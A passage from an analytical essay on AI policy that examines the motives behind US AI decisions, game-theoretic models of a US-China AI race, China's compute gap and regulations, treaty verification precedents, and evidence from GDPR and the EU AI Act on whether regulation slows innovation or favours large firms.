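Rivalry with China is a third possible cause, but the administration did not act on it consistently. In December 2025, the same month as the order about a race with adversaries, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. An administration mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse. Lau and colleagues trace the decision to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

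The decisions that reveal most are those on which the possible motives pull in different directions.

| Decision | Accelerationist principle | Company interests | Security concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | For | Mostly for | Little reason either way |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | For | Mostly for | Little reason either way |
| Chip sales to China, December 2025 | Divided | Nvidia strongly for | Against |
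| Supply-chain label for Anthropic, February 2026 | Against | Against, except for rivals that took over the work | For, in the Pentagon's view |
| Early government access to models, June 2026 | Against | For a short period, if any | For |
| Directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | Against | Against | For |

Accelerationists got the policies they wanted when companies wanted them too, and lost when officials saw a threat to security or to their own authority. Even the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is weak evidence of accelerationist influence, because many AI companies had asked for a shorter review, as Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

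Accelerationist ideas may have mattered more in the proposed 2025 ban on state AI rules. Companies that dislike fifty sets of rules normally ask for a single federal set, but the ban would have suspended the states' rules for ten years without adding federal ones. Companies had an obvious interest in having no rules, but it helped to have a theory that made this sound like a public good. The proposal passed the House as part of a much larger bill, but received only one vote when senators voted on it separately.

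## Does rivalry between countries make AI rules pointless?

Trump justified his December 2025 order against state AI laws partly by citing a race with America's adversaries. Land, Verdon, Andreessen and Thiel have all relied at some point on the same idea, that whoever slows down gets overtaken. Land treats this as a law of history. Politicians usually make the narrower claim that if the United States makes its AI companies careful and China doesn't, the world will end up with Chinese AI that is no safer. Whether they are right depends on what each country gains by rushing and on what it expects the other to do.

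### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. The table shows what each gets, with the American result first.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3 by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a promise to be careful is worthless, because each country would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

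Suppose that an unsafe AI also harms the country that built it, for example by breaking into that country's own banks, so that the payoff from rushing alone falls from 4 to 2. Each country then does best by matching what its rival does. If *p* is the chance that the other country will be careful, the average payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 1 + *p* from rushing, so a country should be careful when *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised *p* from 40% to 60% would lead both countries to switch from rushing to being careful. In the first game, the same inspections would not change either country's decision unless somebody punished cheats.

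Eliezer Yudkowsky believes a superintelligence would kill everyone. If he is right, a country would gain nothing by rushing to build one, even if its rival was already doing so. Andreessen's fear of a Chinese victory makes sense only if AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates, which fits badly with his comparison of AI to a toaster.

Countries also choose more than once. Suppose both play the first game repeatedly, and each is careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A country that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, instead of 3 each time. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if the chance of another round is always one in three or higher. This works only if the other country notices the breach and a single breach doesn't win the race outright. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race of many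 small steps, found that unsafe development becomes rare in a long race if either the chance of being found out or the chance of disaster is high enough.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the winner took 70% of the possible precautions, the chance of disaster is 30%. Each team has a level of enmity towards the others. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity it ranks that success halfway between a disaster and its own success.

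The table applies their formulas to a case where skill and risk-taking matter equally, so the least skilled team would tie with the most skilled team if it took no precautions and the most skilled team took every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
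| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. Less enmity always reduces the danger. Knowing rivals' skill increases it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by its enmity. A team with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of the precautions at full enmity and 60% at half enmity. Better relations can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead.

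The model counts strongly against Verdon's plan to have as many strong competitors as possible. But it assumes that a single winner is harmless if the winner's AI works, whereas Verdon mainly fears what a single winner would do with its power. It also assumes one finish line, which fits a sudden leap to superintelligence better than gradual progress.

Much of the present race is between companies in the same country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for leadership while each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, they get through the "takeoff" period in 18 months, or 69 under a common rule on research. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a government can impose a common rule on its own companies without any of them losing its place among the others. How much they might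 lose to a foreign rival depends on how close that rival is.

### How close is China?

In computing power, China is far behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and will stay far behind it until at least 2028. They wrote for the research group Epoch AI, whose directory entry, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

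Huawei is mainly short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, and Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zheng Ge, a critic of American AI policy, described the reaction in *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding, which builds the part of software that users see, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5, and American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three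 days. The leaderboard covers only one skill, but Zheng also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had visited Moonshot and put the overall gap between American and Chinese models at three to five months.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain part of the difference. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model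 design.

This disagreement matters to the claim that whoever slows down gets overtaken. A developer that learns mostly from American models will slow down when those models stop improving, because it will run out of better answers to copy. Distillation can help it catch up but can't by itself put it ahead. If the official is right, an American slowdown would be safer than accelerationists think, and faster American progress would partly benefit China. If Chinese developers are advancing mainly through their own work, the accelerationists have a stronger case, although the chip shortage would still hold those developers back.

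Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. *Racing to the Precipice* has a similar formula. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A country that always wants a larger lead before slowing down will never slow down. Qian thinks Washington's anxiety about its lead is more psychological than technical, since tests over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

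Trying to keep a rival behind may also make the rival less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) raises this worry, although an idealised experiment is limited evidence about how governments behave.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI, and in some respects it began before the United States or the European Union. Since March 2022, companies there have had to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Rules on AI-made images, audio and video followed in January 2023, and rules on chatbots that August. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the government approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI did not need government approval to release their chatbots in the United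 States.

China's generative AI rules are mainly about political control. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and the 2023 measures exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the Chinese public. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without breaking the measures. The rules are therefore poor evidence that China would be careful about the dangers that worry Yudkowsky or Amodei.

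China's rules show that its government can hold its own companies back, even in the middle of a race. Chinese models still drew closer to American ones over the next three years. But the government has also supported its companies. Tobin, in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, reported in 2025 that it had spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the semiconductor industry. Chinese companies may have kept up despite the rules because of this help, and a country that regulated without helping might do worse.

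The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). At the time, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls. After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, he announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details. The presidents also agreed that humans should stay in control of major military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

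### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one of the most successful treaties restricting a profitable but dangerous technology. Governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. It helped that American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined. Members also stopped buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive, and a common fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

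Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the breach by measuring the gas in the air, without inspecting factories. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and violations are harder to detect than nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which leave radioactive traces. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

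The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, so Soviet cheating supports the accelerationist view less than it seems to. The United States still had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim. It could safely hold back because its rival had little to gain by cheating, but nobody can be confident that a country would gain so little by cheating on rules for the most powerful AI.

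### How governments could check an AI agreement

Computing power is harder to copy and hide than algorithms and trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make it suitable for oversight. Large data centres are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular buyers, officials can measure computing power, and only a few companies control the main steps in making the chips.

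Sastry and colleagues describe an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and ways to check whether a run broke the rules without exposing its contents. They also describe a requirement that several parties approve a risky run, which is the idea behind Buterin's weekly chip signatures. Some of these measures still need basic research, but outsiders can already find a large data centre and estimate its size without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI did at Horinger.

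The hardest thing to check, though, is what the chips inside a data center are computing, which satellite images can't show. That would probably take inspectors or monitoring devices inside the building, and each country would fear that the other was using them to steal secrets. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, so trust may be lowest when an agreement is most urgent. Negotiators would also have to let inspectors check whether a run exceeds the limit without revealing how capable the resulting AI is, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about capabilities makes teams cut corners.

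A register based on sales by Nvidia and its suppliers would miss chips that Huawei makes, so China would have to report those itself. Huawei's output is small for now, which is a reason to begin early. Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on training computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit set in 2027 would by 2030 allow models with abilities that would have required eight times as much computation in 2027. Small specialised models could escape the limit, as Newsom warned in 2024, and distillation lets a small training run reproduce some of the abilities of a large one.

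Verification need not lead to the world government that Thiel fears. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases and factories, with no authority above them. The treaty kept a class of weapons out of both arsenals for most of three decades. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. An AI agreement could also start with two countries, the ones that have most of the computing power. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider AI pact among the G20 countries in 2027, but he would need both the United States and China to accept it, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

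### Which rules does rivalry affect?

Rivalry is a strong argument against a long halt by one country. If Chinese developers are three to five months behind, a year-long American halt could easily let them take the lead, unless they depend so much on American models that their progress would stall too. Supporters of a halt mostly accept this, which is why MIRI's draft treaty has the United States and China acting together.

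Tests before release set a country back much less if companies can continue their research during the tests. If outsiders spend a month testing each finished model while research carries on, every model comes out a month late, but the delays don't add up, so the twelfth model is also only one month late. A four-month lead shrinks to three months for customers and stays at four inside the laboratory. The delays would add up if each test stopped research, so the details of a testing law matter more than whether a country has one.

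Disclosure rules and incident reports barely affect the AI race. Requiring OpenAI to write to the Australian government within 15 days would not have let China overtake the United States. The one real risk is that published reports could give away useful technical details, which companies can avoid by sending those details to officials in confidence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies in the race, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. They signed under pressure from the White House, but they evidently didn't think audits would make them lose their lead.

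Liability usually applies where the harm happens, so a Chinese company that sells AI in the United States would face the same lawsuits as an American one. Open-weight models leave a gap, because anyone can download a model such as Kimi K3, and an American victim would struggle to collect damages from its developer, Moonshot. Zheng says Chinese models already account for more than half of American businesses' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Heavy legal duties on American developers alone could push more customers towards Chinese models. A law can close much of the liability gap by also applying liability to the bank or hospital that installs the model.

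Some rules would help a country stay ahead. A duty to protect models from theft makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them, so Andreessen, who wants American AI to dominate, has good reason to support one. Most countries also have no frontier developer that rules could slow down. Australia, for example, can require companies to report break-ins without falling behind a rival, although some companies may release their products there later.

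## Do AI rules slow innovation and favour large companies?

Some companies already hold products back from places with strict rules. In 2024 Meta declined to release an advanced AI model in the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Meta's complaint was mostly about training on Europeans' data, which falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act.

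The GDPR is the best precedent for judging accelerationists' claims about regulation. It has applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to measure its effects on start-ups and competition. It requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for using personal data, lets people see and erase the data a company holds about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

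### Investment and apps after 2018

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared how the monthly number of investment deals in technology start-ups changed in the EU and the United States after the GDPR, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the EU had 26.1% fewer deals than expected from the American trend. The gap was 31% for companies that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Companies that sell to consumers also lost more than those that sell to businesses. This pattern makes the law a likely cause, because it weighs most on companies that handle many people's data.

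The study covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. It also measures deals, which are only a rough guide to inventions. But some of the damage may have lasted. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to invest alone. A lead investor examines the company and organises the other investors, so start-ups lose that help as well as money when leads stay away.

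The fall in apps was larger, but its cause is less certain. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages doubtful projects also prevents some future successes. This is the best evidence for Verdon's argument that regulators do harm by cutting off variety.

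Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing outdated apps out of its store at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple, which removes old apps continually, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the quarters that followed, much as it had before. Google therefore probably removed many of the apps whose disappearance Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR.

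The reply weakens the figure for new apps less, because their number fell by about half in Apple's store too. But the fall was worldwide. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but a general slowdown in the app business would produce the same pattern in their data. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey is good evidence that the law had an effect, though it suggests one smaller than 47%.

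### Which suppliers websites kept

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested whether the GDPR helped large companies. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers and the market had become 17% more concentrated, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. No regulator had told website owners to prefer large suppliers, but they probably thought a well-known company was less likely to get them into legal trouble.

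By the end of 2018 both changes had vanished, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. The harm to competition may therefore have been mostly temporary, but the rebound doesn't show that competition would recover under a strictly enforced law. Regulators barely enforced the law in 2018, and they first fined websites over this kind of tracking in December 2020. Some sites may have added suppliers again because they noticed the weak enforcement.

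### What carries over to AI

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a bakery with a mailing list, whereas rules for frontier models apply to a handful of developers. The GDPR also reduced the income of many free apps, which relied on advertising that used personal data, but a company that has to report an accident can keep selling its model. Disclosure rules for frontier models are therefore unlikely to halve the number of AI start-ups.

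The "high-risk" part of the EU AI Act resembles the GDPR more closely. It covers AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, whatever the size of the company that makes it. Investors may avoid start-ups in these fields while the requirements are unclear, and a hospital or bank may buy from a large supplier to be safe, as the websites did in 2018.

The GDPR studies also provide more evidence on the law's drawbacks than on its benefits, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from roughly 50% to 44%. Some people would accept fewer apps in exchange for that reduction.

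### The cost of the EU AI Act

The most quoted estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated the €400,000 figure for a small company that uses a high-risk system. For a company with €10 million in annual revenue, that would be 4% of a year's revenue.

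These are forecasts from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. The 17% comes from a study for the European Commission by researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. They later explained that the figure was for a company with none of the required practices in place, such as keeping records and testing for accuracy, so a company that already did some of these things would pay less.

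Nobody can yet check the forecasts, because the high-risk rules have never applied. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, officials were late in producing the technical standards that companies needed, and the lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay gives the EU more time but does not fix the Act's excessive demands.

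The German AI Association (2026), which represents the industry, complained in March that companies could not plan because the Commission had proposed to start the rules whenever the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed start dates. It also reduces paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees, and the original Act already gave small companies priority in official test programmes.

The European Commission expects its changes to digital rules to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 (*Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The German AI Association treats this sum as a measure of how heavy the AI rules are, but it also includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity laws. In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre criticizes the Commission for counting only savings. For example, companies would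 save an estimated €222.75 million a year because they would no longer have to teach their staff about AI, but governments are supposed to offer training instead, and the Commission assumed this would cost them nothing extra. The centre also argues that looser rules can help the largest companies, which have the lawyers to exploit unclear wording. If so, small companies need clear rules at least as much as light ones.

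Researchers disagree about whether the Act's announcement in 2021 affected start-ups and investment. The announcement came only nineteen months before ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money to American companies for reasons unrelated to European law.

### California's law and the state patchwork

California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so its effects are also hard to judge. The largest developers released several frontier models during the year, and the law did not visibly delay any of them. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue above which most of the law's duties apply. The best-known dispute over the law concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own published standards, not the cost of compliance.

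The clearest effect so far is that states are copying one another's laws. New York amended its law to resemble California's, and Illinois passed a similar one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Some differences remain. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), but a company that always reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. According to S&P Global, multinational companies increasingly follow the strictest standard everywhere, so complying with fifty sets of rules costs much less than fifty times as much as complying with one. That approach doesn't help when laws contradict one another or define the same thing differently.

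Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, objects that the frontier laws still affect small companies that build products on the large models, because these companies might pay higher prices or wait longer for a model. Engine gives no figures, however, and the laws place no duties on these companies.

Start-ups have more reason to worry about laws on how companies use AI. Colorado's 2024 law would have required those who develop or use AI for important decisions to assess its effects and manage its risks, though it excused some users with fewer than 50 employees from some of these duties. In 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill because it put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms", according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, so the effects of the state laws that start-ups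 feared most have not been measured either.

Lawmakers can also remove exemptions for small companies. California's law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio covered only services with more than a million monthly users until the state removed that threshold in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Providers of any size must now mark their output and offer a free tool for checking it, though they may use someone else's tool.

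The available cost estimates are poor. Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), asked four language models what a California bill on automated decisions would cost, and got $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The bill was worded so broadly that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. But the models' figures are guesses, and another AEI post calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable".

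### Who asked for rules and who fought them

Large companies mostly did not want California's SB 1047, though they should have if rules protect them from competition, as Andreessen argues. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's own firm. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported it, and Anthropic came close to doing so. Google had another reason to object. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, which is a large part of Google's business.

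Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept companies that already followed federal or European arrangements. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that executives of leading AI companies met Trump in September 2026 and backed a federal policy that favours self-regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz also backed the fund that supports candidates who would override state laws, while Anthropic gave money to the other side.

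Andreessen's claim has better support from 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also proposed licences. OpenAI was then clearly ahead of its rivals. In May 2025, when several of them had caught up, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would behave this way, but the reversal proves little by itself. Altman had also said in 2023 that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, and Washington's attitude to regulation had changed completely by 2025.

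Anthropic's position raises a different suspicion, that it favours rules that give it an advantage over competitors. It had voluntarily published a safety policy before SB 53 required one, so the law cost it less than it cost competitors that had done less. A company can gain from a rule in this way without wanting to shut out start-ups, which the law leaves alone. Dario Amodei's 2026 proposal to let the government block dangerous models could put start-ups at a disadvantage, since later entrants would have to pass the same tests with less money and experience.

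The strongest case for suspecting regulatory capture is the proposal to ban Chinese models. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that the United States and its allies consider banning Chinese models that endangered privacy and security. Its commercial interest in such a ban has since grown, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much cheaper than American models in 2026. A ban would remove American developers' cheapest competitors without imposing any duty on the developers. The security worry may be sincere, but a customer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers sends no data to China. Hidden flaws in the models are a better reason for caution, and governments could address them by testing the models or keeping them out of sensitive systems.

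### Small developers and open-weight models

A computation threshold protects small developers because they can't afford to cross it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, at about $100 million. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is ten times lower, so reaching it would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation, which a well-funded start-up can raise. The European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it (METR, 2026).

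The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and the law would cover more start-ups. Better algorithms would also let some powerful models stay below the computing threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened, therefore advised against basing thresholds on computation alone. SB 53 adds a revenue test, so a start-up that trains a very large model but has less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties.

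Disclosure laws put a fairly light burden on open-weight models. SB 53 lets a developer publish its weights if it also publishes its safety information, and the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. SB 1047 was more threatening because developers feared they would be held responsible for whatever others did with their models. Legislators reduced this risk before the final vote by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a model responsible for the result, and by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

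Licensing would be much harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. Amodei's plan would allow the government to reverse a release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. An official who took that power seriously would have to refuse open publication of any model that might later turn out to be dangerous. Even if every official were honest, that would protect companies that sell access to closed models from the free alternatives that hold their prices down. Safety advocates can fairly answer that caution is needed because an open release can't be recalled. The effect on competition is a drawback of their policy, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

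### What a licence costs a start-up

Getting a licence takes time, and small companies usually have less of it. Medical devices are a useful comparison because American companies need approval before they can sell the riskiest ones. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months longer than the companies that followed, and that small companies were less likely to go first. For a start-up with enough money for 18 months, that delay would use up 40% of its time. Stern also found that approval went considerably faster once regulators had published clear guidelines.

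China is the closest test of how licences affect AI companies, because chatbots there need government approval before public release. The first group approved, in August 2023, included the start-ups Zhipu and Baichuan as well as Baidu. Moonshot, founded that year, has since become one of the country's leading developers. The approval rule evidently did not keep start-ups out of the market. But officials check mainly for political content, and the state also spends heavily on the industry, so China's experience can't show how start-ups would fare under American or European safety licences.
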